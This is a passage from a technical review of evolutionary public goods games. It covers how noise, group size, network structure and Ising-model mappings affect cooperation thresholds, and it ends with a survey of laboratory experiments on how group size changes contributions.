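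As r approaches 4.6005 from below, the loners die out with an exponent of 0.58 ± 0.03, again consistent with directed percolation. This is a more demanding test of the theory than the extinction of cooperators, because the loners leave behind a changing mixture of cooperators and defectors instead of a uniform grid. Szabó and Hauert cite theoretical arguments that a fluctuating background does not change the exponents if its fluctuations are uncorrelated.

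The transition at r = 2 is different. Just above it, small islands of defectors spread through areas of cooperators, loners replace the defectors, and cooperators then replace the loners. As r falls towards 2, defectors become rare, while cooperators and loners approach equal numbers and form larger and larger areas. Szabó and Hauert measured fluctuations as the variance of each strategy's frequency multiplied by the number of players. For cooperators and loners, this grew as (r − 2)^−1.72, so it more than tripled each time r − 2 halved, while the distance over which strategies are correlated roughly doubled.

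For defectors, this measure stayed constant while their average number fell to zero. A grid that is too small can therefore lose its defectors by chance. Cooperators then displace the loners and take over the whole grid, even though r is barely above 2. To avoid this, Szabó and Hauert had to use very large grids and either lower r gradually or start from specially arranged strips of defectors and loners.

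### Payoffs from five groups

In most later work on the square grid, each player collects payoffs from five overlapping groups, one centred on the player and one on each neighbour. With K = 0.5, cooperators survive above r = 3.74 and defectors disappear above r = 5.49. Perc and colleagues treat these as the reference values and describe both transitions as continuous.

Szabó and Hauert's cost of switching may explain part of the gap between 3.74 and their 4.526. The rest probably comes from the overlap between groups, because when each player takes part in five games, a player's total payoff depends on the strategies of 13 players instead of five. Noise does not explain the gap. Payoffs from five games are roughly five times as large, so K = 0.5 has about the same effect as K = 0.1 does with one game.

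When each player earns from five groups instead of one, members of the block of four lead the surrounding defectors by only 0.08 units per game at r = 4.5, down from 0.8. But when a fifth cooperator joins on one side, the block member next to the corner defector still leads by 0.08, whereas with one-group payoffs it would fall behind by 0.1. Five-group payoffs therefore give clusters a smaller advantage at first but make them less vulnerable when their edges become uneven.

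Szolnoki, Perc and Szabó (2009), in *Topology independent impact of noise on cooperation in spatial public goods games*, describe the overlap as indirect links. Two players who are not neighbours can belong to the same group, so their payoffs are connected even though neither can copy the other. With groups of five, the lowest r at which cooperators can survive keeps falling as noise is reduced, whereas moderate noise is best for cooperators when players interact in pairs. On a triangular lattice, where a player's neighbours are often neighbours of each other, less noise helps cooperators even in pairs, which supports this explanation.

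Rescaling payoffs has the same effect as changing the noise. Szolnoki and Chen (2021), in *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations*, multiplied payoffs by 0.266 to make them comparable with those of another game. With the noise K still at 0.5, the survival threshold rose from 3.74 to 4.33. Dividing K by 0.266 instead, to about 1.9, would have changed the copying probabilities in the same way. A threshold is therefore hard to interpret without the payoff rule and the noise.

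Javarone and Battiston (2016), in *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game*, increased K much further on a grid of 10,000 players. The range of r in which both strategies coexist narrowed until, at about K = 10, it shrank to the single point r = 5. At higher K, every run ended in full cooperation or full defection. Near r = 5 either could happen, and the range of r in which both outcomes were possible widened as K rose and payoffs mattered less. A grid of this size may be too small to reveal a very narrow range of coexistence, so the value of 10 is approximate.

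Javarone and Battiston also studied populations in which some players followed the Fermi rule with K = 0.5 and the rest copied at random. Coexistence persisted even when only about 3% of the population considered payoffs.

### Calculating the thresholds

In *Approximate master equations for the spatial public goods game*, Takiguchi and Nemoto (2026) calculated how noise moves the thresholds. Their equations track the share of players in each of ten categories, defined by a player's own strategy and how many of the player's four neighbours cooperate. The method assumes a network without short loops, so it fits a random network in which everyone has four neighbours better than it fits a grid. Payoffs come from one group, as in Szabó and Hauert's model.

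Without noise, cooperators survive above r = 2.5. This is close to the pair approximation's 2.694, which also ignores loops. With very large noise, the threshold is r = 5, and the two strategies no longer coexist.

The noiseless threshold comes from the inequality

m + 1 − m′ > 5/r

Players now copy a neighbour only if that neighbour earns more, so the size of the difference doesn't matter. The left-hand side is a whole number, so changing r affects decisions only when 5/r passes a whole number, at r = 5, 2.5, 1.67 or 1.25. Once r rises past 2.5, a cooperator with just one more cooperating neighbour than an adjacent defector always earns more than that defector. The fraction of cooperators jumps at r = 2.5 and r = 5 and is constant in between.

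The copying rule causes these jumps. Even a little noise makes the copying probabilities change smoothly with r, and the measured continuous transitions all come from simulations with noise. The jumps do not by themselves imply hysteresis, because they differ from those in games with increasing returns, where two outcomes are stable at the same r.

At very large noise, players copy almost at random, and payoffs only slightly bias their choices. Takiguchi and Nemoto show that random copying sorts the network into clusters and that, across all pairs of neighbours with different strategies, the cooperators then have on average as many cooperating neighbours as the defectors. A cooperator's average advantage is therefore r/5 − 1, for the same reason as in a well-mixed population, and it is zero at r = 5.

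Defectors can survive without noise when r is above 5. A lone defector earns more than its neighbours, so one of them copies it. The two defectors now each have only three cooperating neighbours and earn less than the cooperators around them, so one switches back to cooperating. The cluster alternates between one member and two, moving across the network. Clusters merge when they meet but never die out or multiply, so their decline does not belong to the directed percolation universality class. In simulations of up to 100,000 players, the fraction of defectors fell in inverse proportion to time until one cluster was left.

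Simulations on random networks agreed with the equations at both extremes of noise. They agreed less well at low but non-zero noise, where the simulations had a sharp boundary near r = 4 that the equations did not reproduce. Takiguchi and Nemoto attribute the discrepancy to the limited size of the simulations and the limited accuracy of the approximation.

### A different well-mixed baseline

Takiguchi and Nemoto say that cooperators cannot survive in a well-mixed population, without the usual condition that r is below 5. Their result differs because players compare themselves with neighbours. In the usual calculation, the cooperator and defector being compared belong to separate random groups. In theirs, each belongs to the other's group, and only the other three places in each group are filled at random. Each group therefore has 3x + 1 cooperators on average, where x is the fraction of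 cooperators in the population.

| r = 10, half the population cooperates | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| Usual calculation | 5 | 4 |
| Takiguchi and Nemoto | 4 | 5 |

In their version, a defector earns one unit more than a cooperator at every value of r, just as it does when the whole population shares a single pot. Comparing the network with this baseline exaggerates the effect of fixed neighbours, because it makes all cooperation seem to depend on them. Under the usual baseline, cooperation depends on fixed neighbours only when r is below 5.

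### Empty sites

Real populations do not fill every site on a grid. In *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) left a random fraction of sites permanently empty. Each player collected payoffs from up to five groups, and K was 0.5. Cooperation at low r was most common when about 62% of sites were occupied on a square grid and about 55% on a triangular lattice.

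Both values are slightly above the lattice's percolation threshold, the density at which occupied sites first form a connected cluster that spans the lattice (59% on the square grid and 50% on the triangular one). Below this threshold, players form separate clusters and cooperation cannot spread between them. Far above it, defectors can reach and break up most clusters of cooperators. When Wang and colleagues let players copy anyone in their groups instead of only nearest neighbours, the population became connected at a lower density, and the best density fell as well.

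Part of the benefit comes from smaller groups. At a density of 62%, the group centred on a player has about 3.5 members on average instead of five, so each contribution returns more to the player who made it. Percolation explains why thinning the population further stops helping. Wang and colleagues call the relationship a universal law, which is a strong claim to base on two lattices and one change to the copying rule.

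This kind of percolation describes a fixed map of occupied sites, whereas directed percolation describes colonies that spread and die over time. Permanent gaps may change the exponents, because the usual conditions for directed percolation exclude fixed differences between places. Perc and colleagues warn that such differences can create favourable patches where a losing strategy survives for a very long time, and the rate of its decline then depends on the model's parameters.

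### Is the population a magnet?

In the Ising model of a magnet, each atom points up or down. A coupling J lowers the energy when neighbouring atoms agree, and a field h favours one direction. Cooperators can be loosely compared to atoms pointing up, r to the field and K to the temperature. The resemblance goes further when players may abstain. The fluctuation exponent near r = 2 is then 1.72, close to the Ising value of 7/4, and the correlation distance also grows as it does in the two-dimensional Ising model.

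Szabó and Hauert nevertheless thought that the game could not be mapped directly onto the magnet, because the outcome also depends on the loners' payoff, which has no counterpart in the magnet. Even without loners, the match would not be exact. Players who only imitate each other can never leave a state in which everyone plays the same strategy, whereas a magnet in equilibrium above absolute zero has no such absorbing states. Two systems can have the same exponents even if their energies follow different equations, as the two-species game of Hauert and Szabó also suggests.

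Later attempts mostly replace imitation with players who compare their own two options. Adami and Hintze did this for players in a line who form groups of three. When they minimised the energy of the whole line, which is equivalent to maximising the population's total payoff, the majority switched to cooperation at r = 1. When they minimised the energy of one player at a time, the switch came at r = 3, as it should for groups of three. The difference between the fractions of cooperators and defectors is then

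tanh[(r/3 − 1)/(2K)]

Adami and Hintze call the change of sign at r = 3 a phase transition and confirm its position with simulations of 1,024 players. But the formula is smooth for any K above zero. At K = 0.2, for example, cooperation rises gradually from 38% at r = 2.7 to 62% at r = 3.3. The curve does not become sharper in a larger population.

Benjamin and Sarkar (2018), in *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit*, object that Adami and Hintze's method, applied to a two-player public goods game, always predicts a majority of free-riders, even when contributing earns a player more. Their own mapping correctly puts the switch for pairs at r = 2, but it also gives J = 0, which means the players do not influence one another. Their result is the same as Adami and Hintze's single-player formula with groups of two instead of three. It is just as smooth, although they too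 call it a phase transition.

*Thermodynamic susceptibility as a measure of cooperative behavior in social dilemmas* (2019) uses the same type of mapping and states that the mapping captures only a game's Nash equilibrium, not the outcome that is best for the players as a group. The mapping therefore cannot represent how copying leads a population to one outcome or another.

*Asymmetric games on networks* (2024) gives an exact condition for pairwise games in which players follow the logit rule. If the condition holds, the game is equivalent to an Ising model in which J is a quarter of

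(payoff when both cooperate + payoff when both defect) − (payoff to a lone cooperator + payoff to a lone defector)

In the standard game between pairs, this is (r − 1 + 0) − (r/2 − 1 + r/2), which is zero. The coupling vanishes because a contribution returns the same amount whatever the other player does. The same is true in larger groups, so under the logit rule with payoffs from one group, the long-run fraction of cooperators is

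x = 1/(1 + exp[−(r/n − 1)/K])

on any network. For groups of five and K = 0.1, that is 27% at r = 4.5 and 50% at r = 5. Clusters give no protection and there is no threshold at which cooperators die out. The continuous transition on the grid therefore depends on imitation as well as on fixed neighbours.

A coupling appears if returns are not constant. If the second contribution in a pair adds δ times as much to the pot as the first, the coupling is J = r(δ − 1)/8. Increasing returns (δ > 1) make J positive, as in an ordinary magnet, so a large grid of such players could have a true phase transition at low noise. Diminishing returns (δ < 1) make J negative, which favours neighbours who choose differently.

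Bruggeman and Sprik (2020), in *Cooperation for public goods under uncertainty*, assume the coupling from the start. They model people who cannot estimate their payoffs, such as protesters confronting a dictatorship, and instead conform to their neighbours. Everyone begins by defecting, and the equivalent of temperature is turmoil, which makes some people cooperate by accident. At a critical level of turmoil, these accidents set off a cascade of cooperation. At much higher levels, people switch between cooperating and defecting at random.

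The critical level is much lower in small networks. Bruggeman and Sprik link this to evidence that small subgroups commit most of the violence when groups clash. Small groups have an advantage for a different reason than in the public goods game, because r does not affect anyone's choice in this model. A few accidental cooperators make up a larger share of a small group, so they can more easily win over the rest.

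## How group size moves the threshold on lattices and networks

On a square grid, cooperators in large groups can survive at a much lower marginal return, r/n, than cooperators in small groups, but they still need a larger multiplication factor, r. If r stays the same as members join, a public good can therefore have a critical group size even when players have fixed neighbours.

### Groups of 5 to 445

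In *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, Szolnoki and Perc (2011) enlarged the groups on a square grid from a player and four neighbours to discs of up to 445 players. With groups of n players, each player belongs to n groups, one centred on itself and one on each co-player, and adds up the payoffs from all of them. Because the total grows with n, they raised the noise K in proportion.

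They also varied whom players could copy: only the four nearest neighbours, anyone in the group centred on the player, or anyone in any of the player's groups. In all three versions, cooperators needed a lower r/n as groups grew. Even in very large groups, the required r/n did not appear to approach 1, the well-mixed value. It fell most when players could copy only their nearest neighbours and least when they could copy anyone in any of their groups.

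Larger groups can drastically reduce the r/n that cooperators need to survive. Szolnoki and Perc write that they can do this for r itself, but cooperators in groups of five survive above r = 3.74, while in the simulations those in groups of 301 die out even at an r of about 72. The table lists four cases in which defectors take over.

| Group size n | Whom players can copy | r/n | r |
|---|---|---|---|
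| 5 | their own central group | 0.74 | 3.7 |
| 301 | their own central group | 0.24 | 72 |
| 5 | all their groups | 0.70 | 3.5 |
| 445 | all their groups | 0.60 | 267 |

When two groups have the same r/n, the larger one has a far more valuable good. At r/n = 0.5, a contribution of one unit produces 2.5 units in a group of five and about 150 in a group of 301. Comparing groups this way suits goods like Olson's tax lobby, where newcomers do not reduce each member's benefit. The extra value would not change which strategy wins in a well-mixed population, but it can on the grid. The effect of group size is therefore real, but we can infer little from it about goods whose benefit to each person shrinks as more people share them.

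### Income from distant cooperators

A straight border between cooperators and defectors shows why the extra value matters. Each member of a group receives r times the group's fraction of cooperators. In groups of five, a cooperator on the border earns 0.44r − 1 more per game than the defector next to it. In groups of 301, the two players share most of their groups, and the average fraction of cooperators is only about 5.5 percentage points higher in the cooperator's groups than in the defector's. At r = 72, that difference still gives the cooperator about 4 more units per game, which exceeds the 1 unit it contributes.

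For disc-shaped groups, cooperators do better than defectors along a straight border if r is above roughly √n, or equivalently if r/n is above roughly 1/√n. Larger groups therefore make this condition easier to meet when r/n is fixed and harder when r is fixed. Cooperators need more than this to survive, because borders become uneven and defectors appear inside cooperative areas.

The range of imitation matters because copying mixes the strategies. If players can copy people as far away as those they play with, cooperators and defectors become scattered through the same groups and receive similar shares. If players copy only their neighbours, the strategies stay in larger blocks, and cooperators near the border earn from many cooperators behind them who are too far from the defectors to copy them. Szolnoki and Perc find that cooperation does best when players earn from people they cannot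 imitate. They note that earlier work on pairwise games had found the opposite.

They checked this with a version in which players earned only from the group centred on themselves. When players could still copy anyone in any of their groups, the required r/n fell to a minimum at an optimal group size and then rose again as groups grew, though it stayed below the 0.915 required in the smallest groups.

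### The late return of defectors

When defectors win in groups of five, they advance steadily along their border with the cooperators. In groups of 301, cooperators first overrun the defectors' territory and seem to have won, but a few surviving defectors then spread back through the cooperators and eliminate them. In Szolnoki and Perc's example, this took about 400 steps, each giving every player an average of one chance to pass on its strategy.

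A defector does best when it is alone. At n = 301 and r/n = 0.24, a lone defector earns about 0.98 units more per game than the cooperators next to it, which is almost the full cost of contributing. Its defection lowers their income nearly as much as its own, because they belong to nearly the same groups. In groups of five at r/n = 0.74, the difference is only 0.56, because three of each neighbour's five groups don't include the defector.

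A larger group can also contain more defectors before they lose their advantage. A defector earns more than a distant cooperator whose groups have no defectors, as long as the defector's own groups contain fewer than n/r defectors. That allows four defectors per group at r/n = 0.24 but only one at 0.74. Perc and colleagues say this opportunity for rare defectors limits how far larger groups can help.

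### Why a critical size survives

Szolnoki and Perc chose the cases where cooperators die out at n = 5 and n = 301 to be about equally far below the survival threshold. The threshold r/n for groups of five is 3.74/5, or 0.748, so the threshold for groups of 301 should be near 0.25, which means an r of about 75. As the group grows sixtyfold, the required r/n falls to about a third and the required r rises about twentyfold.

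If the required r follows a power law between these two sizes, a good with r = 20 would support some cooperation in groups of up to about 50, compared with 20 in a well-mixed population. This is a rough interpolation, but it shows how fixed neighbours can raise the critical size without removing it. The critical size would disappear only if the required r stopped rising as groups grew, so that the required r/n fell as fast as 1/n.

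A smaller comparison by Szolnoki and colleagues in 2009 fits the same pattern. When they replaced pairs on a square grid with groups of five, cooperators survived at a lower r/n but needed a slightly higher r/n to eliminate defectors, so the range in which both strategies coexist widened at both ends. In terms of r, the larger groups again did worse, needing 3.74 at the noise level used here, while pairs never need more than 2 at any noise level.

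Overlapping groups also made different lattices respond similarly to noise. When individuals played in pairs, cooperators did best at moderate noise on the honeycomb and square lattices, but not on the triangular lattice. When they played in groups of four on the honeycomb lattice, five on the square or seven on the triangular, cooperators did better with less noise on all three. The thresholds still differed between lattices.

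### When larger groups are more productive

Many goods fall between a fixed r and a fixed r/n. *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations* simulates 5,000 players on a random network with six neighbours each on average. Every player and its neighbours form a group, so group sizes vary around seven. Groups of eleven or more receive the full r, and smaller groups receive

r × [(n − 1)/10]^b

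With b = 2, only groups close to the ceiling get much of it, while small groups lose less with b = 0.5. The simulations use the average r across all groups as the control parameter so that the versions can be compared. The table shows the averages that produced similar overall levels of cooperation.

| How r depends on group size | Average r |
|---|---|
| same for all groups | 5.11 |
| b = 0.5 | 4.50 |
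| b = 1 | 3.93 |
| b = 2 | 3.51 |

The lowest average r at which any cooperators survive drops by almost half when b = 2. Small groups cooperate more than large ones when r is uniform, but large groups cooperate more when they receive the higher r.

Part of the gain comes from how the versions are matched. Fixing the average r also fixes the average marginal return across all memberships, at one seventh of the average r. But large groups receive more contributions, so giving them the higher r makes the average contribution more productive. For b = 2, I estimate from the network's degree distribution that a fully cooperative population would produce about 24% more than with a uniform r. This increase alone is too small to explain a halving of the threshold.

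At an average r of 3.51 with b = 2, r is about 8.7 in the largest groups but only 0.78 in groups of four, so a group of four returns less in total than its members contribute. Cooperators still contribute to these small groups because each player uses the same strategy in all its groups.

On a scale-free network, where a few hubs have very many neighbours, large groups cooperate more even under a uniform r, because successful hubs spread their strategy to their neighbours. Raising r for large groups also increases cooperation when returns are low. At an average r of 4, cooperators die out under a uniform r but make up about 20% of players with b = 1 and 50% with b = 2. Giving small groups the higher r has no clear benefit. On the random network, it slightly increases cooperation when the average r is low and reduces it when the average is higher.

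### Groups as separate games

On a lattice, the map of neighbours determines who shares a group. A hypergraph lists the groups directly, and each group, called a hyperedge, plays its own game. Two people can then work together on one project without each joining all of the other's projects. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues adopted hypergraphs partly because an ordinary network doesn't uniquely determine which players form a group.

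The review *Networks beyond pairwise interactions* (2020) reports that if each player belongs to enough randomly chosen groups, the game behaves as it does in a well-mixed population, whatever the group size. Group size can matter when players belong to fewer groups. In *Cooperation in Public Goods Games over Uniform Random Hypergraphs with Game Transitions*, Wei, Xiong and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 players who each belonged to about seven groups. Players copied the highest earner in one of their groups, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. The table shows the returns that Wei and colleagues chose to represent three levels of difficulty, with r in brackets.

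| Group size n | Cooperation dies out | Cooperation barely survives | Cooperation is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.775 (2.33) | 0.825 (2.48) | 0.875 (2.63) |
| 4 | 0.72 (2.88) | 0.77 (3.08) | 0.82 (3.28) |

Groups of four sustain cooperation at a lower r/n than groups of three, so Wei and colleagues conclude that larger groups promote cooperation. But groups of four still need a higher r. At r = 2.8, cooperation would survive in groups of three but not in groups of four. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* doesn't divide r by n and, consistent with this, finds that groups of three face a stronger dilemma than pairs when players take part in the same number of games.

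Wei and colleagues also let each group switch between a rich state and a poor one with a lower r. The probability of entering or staying in the rich state is the group's fraction of cooperators raised to the power α. At α = 2, one defector reduces this probability to 25% in a pair but only to 64% in a group of five. When returns are low, a higher α makes cooperation harder to sustain because groups with defectors lose the rich state. When returns are higher, a higher α helps cooperators because the groups that stay rich consist mostly of cooperators.

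### Mixing pairs and trios

Let τ be the fraction of games that have three players, with the rest played in pairs. A lone cooperator in a well-mixed population gets back r/2 in pairs and r/3 in trios, so Llabrés and colleagues find that cooperators can spread from small numbers if

r > 6/(3 − τ)

The threshold rises from 2 to 3 as trios replace pairs. Full cooperation has its own threshold, which depends on whether returns increase or diminish. Let δ₂ and δ₃ be the factors by which each further contribution changes in value in pairs and trios. Full cooperation is stable if

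r > 6/[3δ₂(1 − τ) + 2δ₃²τ]

If returns diminish in both kinds of game, or increase in both, mixing the games only moves the thresholds. If returns diminish in one and increase in the other, cooperation can rise gradually and then jump, which cannot happen in games of a single size with one value of δ. With δ₂ = 0.5, δ₃ = 1.8 and a quarter of games played in trios, cooperators first appear at r = 2.182, and their share grows smoothly to 51% at r = 2.249, then jumps to 100%. If r falls again, full cooperation lasts until r = 2.186. Between 2.186 and 2.249, the population can settle at either a mixture or full cooperation, depending on its history.

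Playing more of the games in trios can also create a barrier to cooperation that pairs do not have. With the same δ₂ and δ₃ and r = 2.5, everyone ends up cooperating if 40% of games are in trios. If 80% of games are in trios, full cooperation is still stable, but a population needs about 9% cooperators at the start to reach it.

Llabrés and colleagues then placed 2,400 players on hypergraphs in which each player belonged to an average of six pairs and two trios. When every player had the same number of games, the results stayed close to the well-mixed prediction. They attribute this partly to their copying rule, in which players compare themselves with one random group-mate, so the result doesn't contradict the lower thresholds that Wei and colleagues found.

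On scale-free hypergraphs, cooperation started at a lower r, and some values of r had two different stable mixtures. When the 5% of players who cooperated at the start were all hubs, cooperation took over at a much lower r than when they were the least connected players. Starting from the least connected players, it needed a higher r than in a well-mixed population. Cooperation also spread more easily if the players in the most pairs were also in the most trios.

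Players in this model add up the payoffs from all their games, so a hub in a cooperative neighbourhood earns more simply because it plays more. Some real hubs may lack this advantage. Rao and Huang divide payoffs by the number of games to avoid giving hubs this advantage. Llabrés and colleagues do not report how much of the effect would remain if they did the same.

### What makes the transition abrupt

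Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023), in *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, found that enough three-player games can rescue cooperation from a pairwise prisoner's dilemma. In their games, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A lone defector among cooperators earns T, which is above 1, and a lone cooperator among defectors earns S, which is below 0. In trios, however, a player whose co-players are one cooperator and one defector earns more by cooperating. Let a be twice that gain. A state with many cooperators becomes possible when the fraction of trios exceeds

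[T − S − 1 + 2√(−S(T − 1))]/(a + T − S − 1)

For T = 1.5, S = −0.5 and a = 5, the threshold is reached when one third of the games are trios. At that point, the stable fraction of cooperators jumps from zero to one half. When half the games are trios, the stable fraction is 79%, but a population needs at least 21% cooperators at the start to reach it. Simulations of 1,000 players on random hypergraphs agreed closely with the formula.

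The jump depends on the payoffs in the trios, which resemble those of a good that needs two contributors. In the standard public goods game with r below 3, a player in a trio gets back less than they contribute, whatever the others do, so a is negative. Adding such trios to pairs makes it harder for cooperation to start, as the formula from Llabrés and colleagues shows. Three-player games can therefore help or hurt cooperation, depending on how the value of contributions changes with their number.

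Villegas and Meloni reproduced the jump without any three-player games. In their model, a meeting between two cooperators leaves a short-lived memory that can later turn a defector into a cooperator, while other memories work against cooperation. With matching rates, this model had the same thresholds as the three-player model and required the same initial fraction of cooperators. *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems* (2026) likewise argues that an abrupt onset with two stable outcomes does not show whether group interactions are essential. A series of two-person meetings could also produce a sudden change in cooperation.

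### Groups that form and dissolve

*The dynamics of casual groups can keep free-riders at bay* (Fontanari and Santos, 2024) models groups that people often join and leave, such as those on a pavement or in a playground. People leave their groups at one rate and, once alone, join others at another. Each group faces a volunteer's dilemma in which volunteers share the cost of a task. That cost is a fraction c of the benefit each person receives from the task.

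If everyone else volunteers, a free-rider in a group of n saves c/n. But a free-rider who is alone gets nothing, because nobody else does the work. Let p_n be the fraction of groups that have n members, counting people on their own as groups of one. Full cooperation is stable if

c < p₁/(p₁ + p₂/2 + p₃/3 + …)

In groups of a fixed size above one, free-riders can never disappear, because a single free-rider always benefits from the others' work. Full cooperation becomes possible when individuals spend some time alone.

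The table gives the limit on c when lone individuals join groups at five times the rate at which members leave. The last column uses a different weighting, which Fontanari and Santos also consider.

| How people choose a group | Mean group size | Limit, each group counted once | Limit, each person counted once |
|---|---|---|---|
| all groups equally attractive | 2.15 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| attraction proportional to size | 2.79 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

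If attraction is proportional to size and people hardly ever leave, the mean group size grows indefinitely. If each group counts once, the limit on c still stays above 6/π², or about 0.61, so free-riders disappear whenever c is below that value. But if each person counts once, the limit is p₁, which falls to zero. People who move among these groups spend more of their time in large ones, so counting each person once seems closer to the situation the model describes.

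In the standard public goods game, it also matters whether the average of 1/n counts each person once or each group once. If it counts each person once, the average is one divided by the mean group size, so the critical r equals the mean group size however much sizes vary. The critical r is lower if each group counts once, and for the first row of the table it would be 1.63 instead of 2.15.

Zhang and Tang (2024), in *Effects of group size and noise on cooperation*, simulated a population of 100,000 in which temporary groups of one to five members form at random, play once and dissolve. The population ended in full cooperation or a mixture of cooperators and defectors, depending on its starting point, and it showed hysteresis as r rose and fell. With low noise, a single defector could not invade a cooperating population above r ≈ 2.75, slightly below the average group size of three.

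This result comes from an unusual copying rule. Zhang and Tang compare the total earnings of a group's cooperators with those of its defectors, which gives the more numerous side an advantage. In a group of five with one defector and r = 3, the defector earns 2.4 and each cooperator earns 1.4, but the four cooperators earn 5.6 together and are more likely to pass on their strategy. Larger groups protect established cooperators in this model because they can outnumber a lone defector by more. If players compared individual earnings within the group, the defector would win at every group size above one.

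## What experiments and field studies find about group size

In the linear model, the critical group size is n = r, but public goods experiments rarely include groups on both sides of it. Experimenters choose r below n to create a dilemma, so every group they test is above the threshold, where the model predicts that contributions will die out. In practice, contributions decline slowly and seldom reach zero. The experiments can therefore show only whether the level of contributions changes suddenly or gradually as groups grow.

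### Groups of 4 to 100

In *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, Isaac and Walker (1988) compared groups of four and ten with marginal returns, r/n, of 0.30 and 0.75. In each of ten rounds, players divided tokens between a private account and a group account. A higher marginal return raised contributions. Group size made no significant difference at a given marginal return, but larger groups contributed less when their marginal return was lower than that of smaller groups.

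Critics replied that ten people hardly make a large group. Isaac, Walker and Williams therefore ran 87 more experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 (*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, 1994). No laboratory could seat 100 people, so most of the students logged in from campus over several days. These students earned extra credit instead of money.

At a marginal return of 0.30, groups of 40 and 100 contributed more than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75, group size made no discernible difference. Groups of 100 contributed about 30–40% of their tokens, but their willingness to contribute was probably higher, because the software recorded a zero for anyone who missed a round. In the later rounds, 35–45% of students in these groups did so. If 40% missed a round and the average contribution was 35%, those who took part would have given an average of 58% of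 their tokens. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session contributed more than the extra-credit groups.

These comparisons keep r/n fixed, so the linear model predicts no effect of size and therefore no threshold. But the reward for full cooperation rises from 10 cents per player per round in groups of four to $14.50 in groups of 100, and people seem to respond to it.

Whether larger groups contribute more or less also depends on the marginal return. In *Cooperation in Small Groups*, Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton (2013) compared groups of four and eight. The larger groups contributed more when the marginal return was low and less when it was high.

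### The same experiments at a fixed multiplication factor

A test of Olson's argument and of the critical size n = r needs groups that differ in size but have the same r. These experiments happen to include some such groups.

Isaac and colleagues compared groups of different sizes with the same r. At r = 3, groups of four with a marginal return of 0.75 consistently contributed more than groups of ten with a return of 0.30. At r = 30, contributions did not differ between groups of 40 and groups of 100. When the marginal return for groups of 40 was only 0.03 (r = 1.2), their contributions dropped to about the same low level as those of groups of four at that r.

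In *The Logic of Collective Action Revisited*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues linked four German laboratories over the internet so that up to 100 people could play together for cash. They tested 13 combinations of group size and return, with eight groups for each. At a fixed marginal return of 0.04, average contributions rose from 10.3% of the endowment in groups of 30 to 15.5% in groups of 40, 20.2% in groups of 60 and 22.8% in groups of 100. Most of this increase disappears when r is held constant across group sizes.

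| Multiplication factor r | Group sizes compared | Average contributions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20, 30, 60 | 12.0%, 10.3%, 11.1% |
| 2 | 8, 100 | 26.9%, 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 40, 60 | 19.0%, 20.2% |
| 3.6 | 30, 60 | 25.6%, 26.0% |

Group size hardly matters between 20 and 60 members. Groups of eight contributed twice as much as groups of 100, and groups of 30, with a slightly lower r of 1.8, fell in between at 19.5%. Contributions seem to decline gradually as groups grow.

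Weimann and colleagues reject Olson's claim about large groups, partly because groups of 100 with a marginal return of 0.04 contributed about as much as groups of eight with a return of 0.25. But r was 4 in the large groups and 2 in the small ones. When r was 2 in both, the large groups gave half as much as the small ones on average, and 3.7% compared with 12.6% in the last round. Olson was wrong that large groups would contribute almost nothing from the start, but he may have been right that they contribute less than small ones.

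A calculation by Isaac and colleagues helps to explain why size matters less in large groups. They suggest that people contribute to encourage others, and work out how much each other member must give, per unit of one's own contribution, for the contributor to break even. In terms of r and n, this is

(n − r)/(r(n − 1))

which is also the chance of another round that grim trigger requires, so with r fixed it levels off as groups grow. For r = 3, it rises from 0.11 in groups of four to 0.26 in groups of ten. For r = 1.2, it is 0.78 in groups of four and 0.83 in groups of 40. However, it differs little between groups of eight and 100 with r = 2 (0.43 and 0.49), so it does not explain why their contributions differed so much.

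Weimann and colleagues prefer to explain contributions using the gap between the marginal return and 1/n, the lowest return at which contributing benefits the group. A quadratic curve in this gap fits most of their data better than the alternatives they tried, but it is unreliable outside the range they tested. For example, their fitted curve for average contributions gives minus 36% for an ordinary group of four with a marginal return of 0.5.

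### Signs of two stable outcomes

In the experiments by Weimann and colleagues, the standard deviation in contributions between groups of 20 or more was never above six percentage points. A spread this small makes it unlikely that large groups have two widely separated stable levels of contribution, since some groups playing under the same rules would then end up near the high level and others near the low one.

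Cooperation also declined gradually, rather than lasting for a long time and then collapsing as it does in Huberman and Glance's model. When Isaac and colleagues had two groups of ten play for 40 rounds with r = 3, average contributions fell slowly from 57.5% to 6.8%. In a 60-round experiment, they fell from 51% to 19.2%. The decline was slower when players knew more rounds were coming. Group averages changed gradually even though individual players often switched abruptly between high and low contributions.

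In *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games*, Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues (2019) studied groups of up to 1,000 people, who made one decision a day for two weeks. The marginal return was 0.1 in the group of 100 and 0.01 in the group of 1,000, so r was 10 in both. Average contributions started at nearly half the endowment and followed indistinguishable paths. This is strong evidence against a large effect of group size between 100 and 1,000 members, at least for this r, but a single group of 1,000 isn't enough to rule out a small effect.

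The information that players received mattered more. Those who learned only the group's average mostly made middling contributions. Two groups of 100 saw how many people had chosen each amount but not the average. By the sixth round, their members had split into those who gave everything and those who gave nothing. Average contributions did not differ greatly from those in the other groups, so the usual order parameter would not have shown the change. Pereda and colleagues suggest that players were following the crowd.

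### One decision, no repetition

In repeated games, people react to one another, which makes the effect of group size harder to isolate. Barcelo and Capraro (2014), in *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, recruited participants online and had each person make a single decision in one of two games.

In the public goods game, players could contribute up to 10 cents at a marginal return of 0.5. In the n-person prisoner's dilemma, they could give up 10 cents to provide 30 cents that the other players shared equally.

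| Game | Group size | Participants | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | 4 | 62 | 39% of the endowment |
| Public goods game | 40 | 66 | 69% of the endowment |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 75 | 41% of players |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 11 | 78 | 26% of players |

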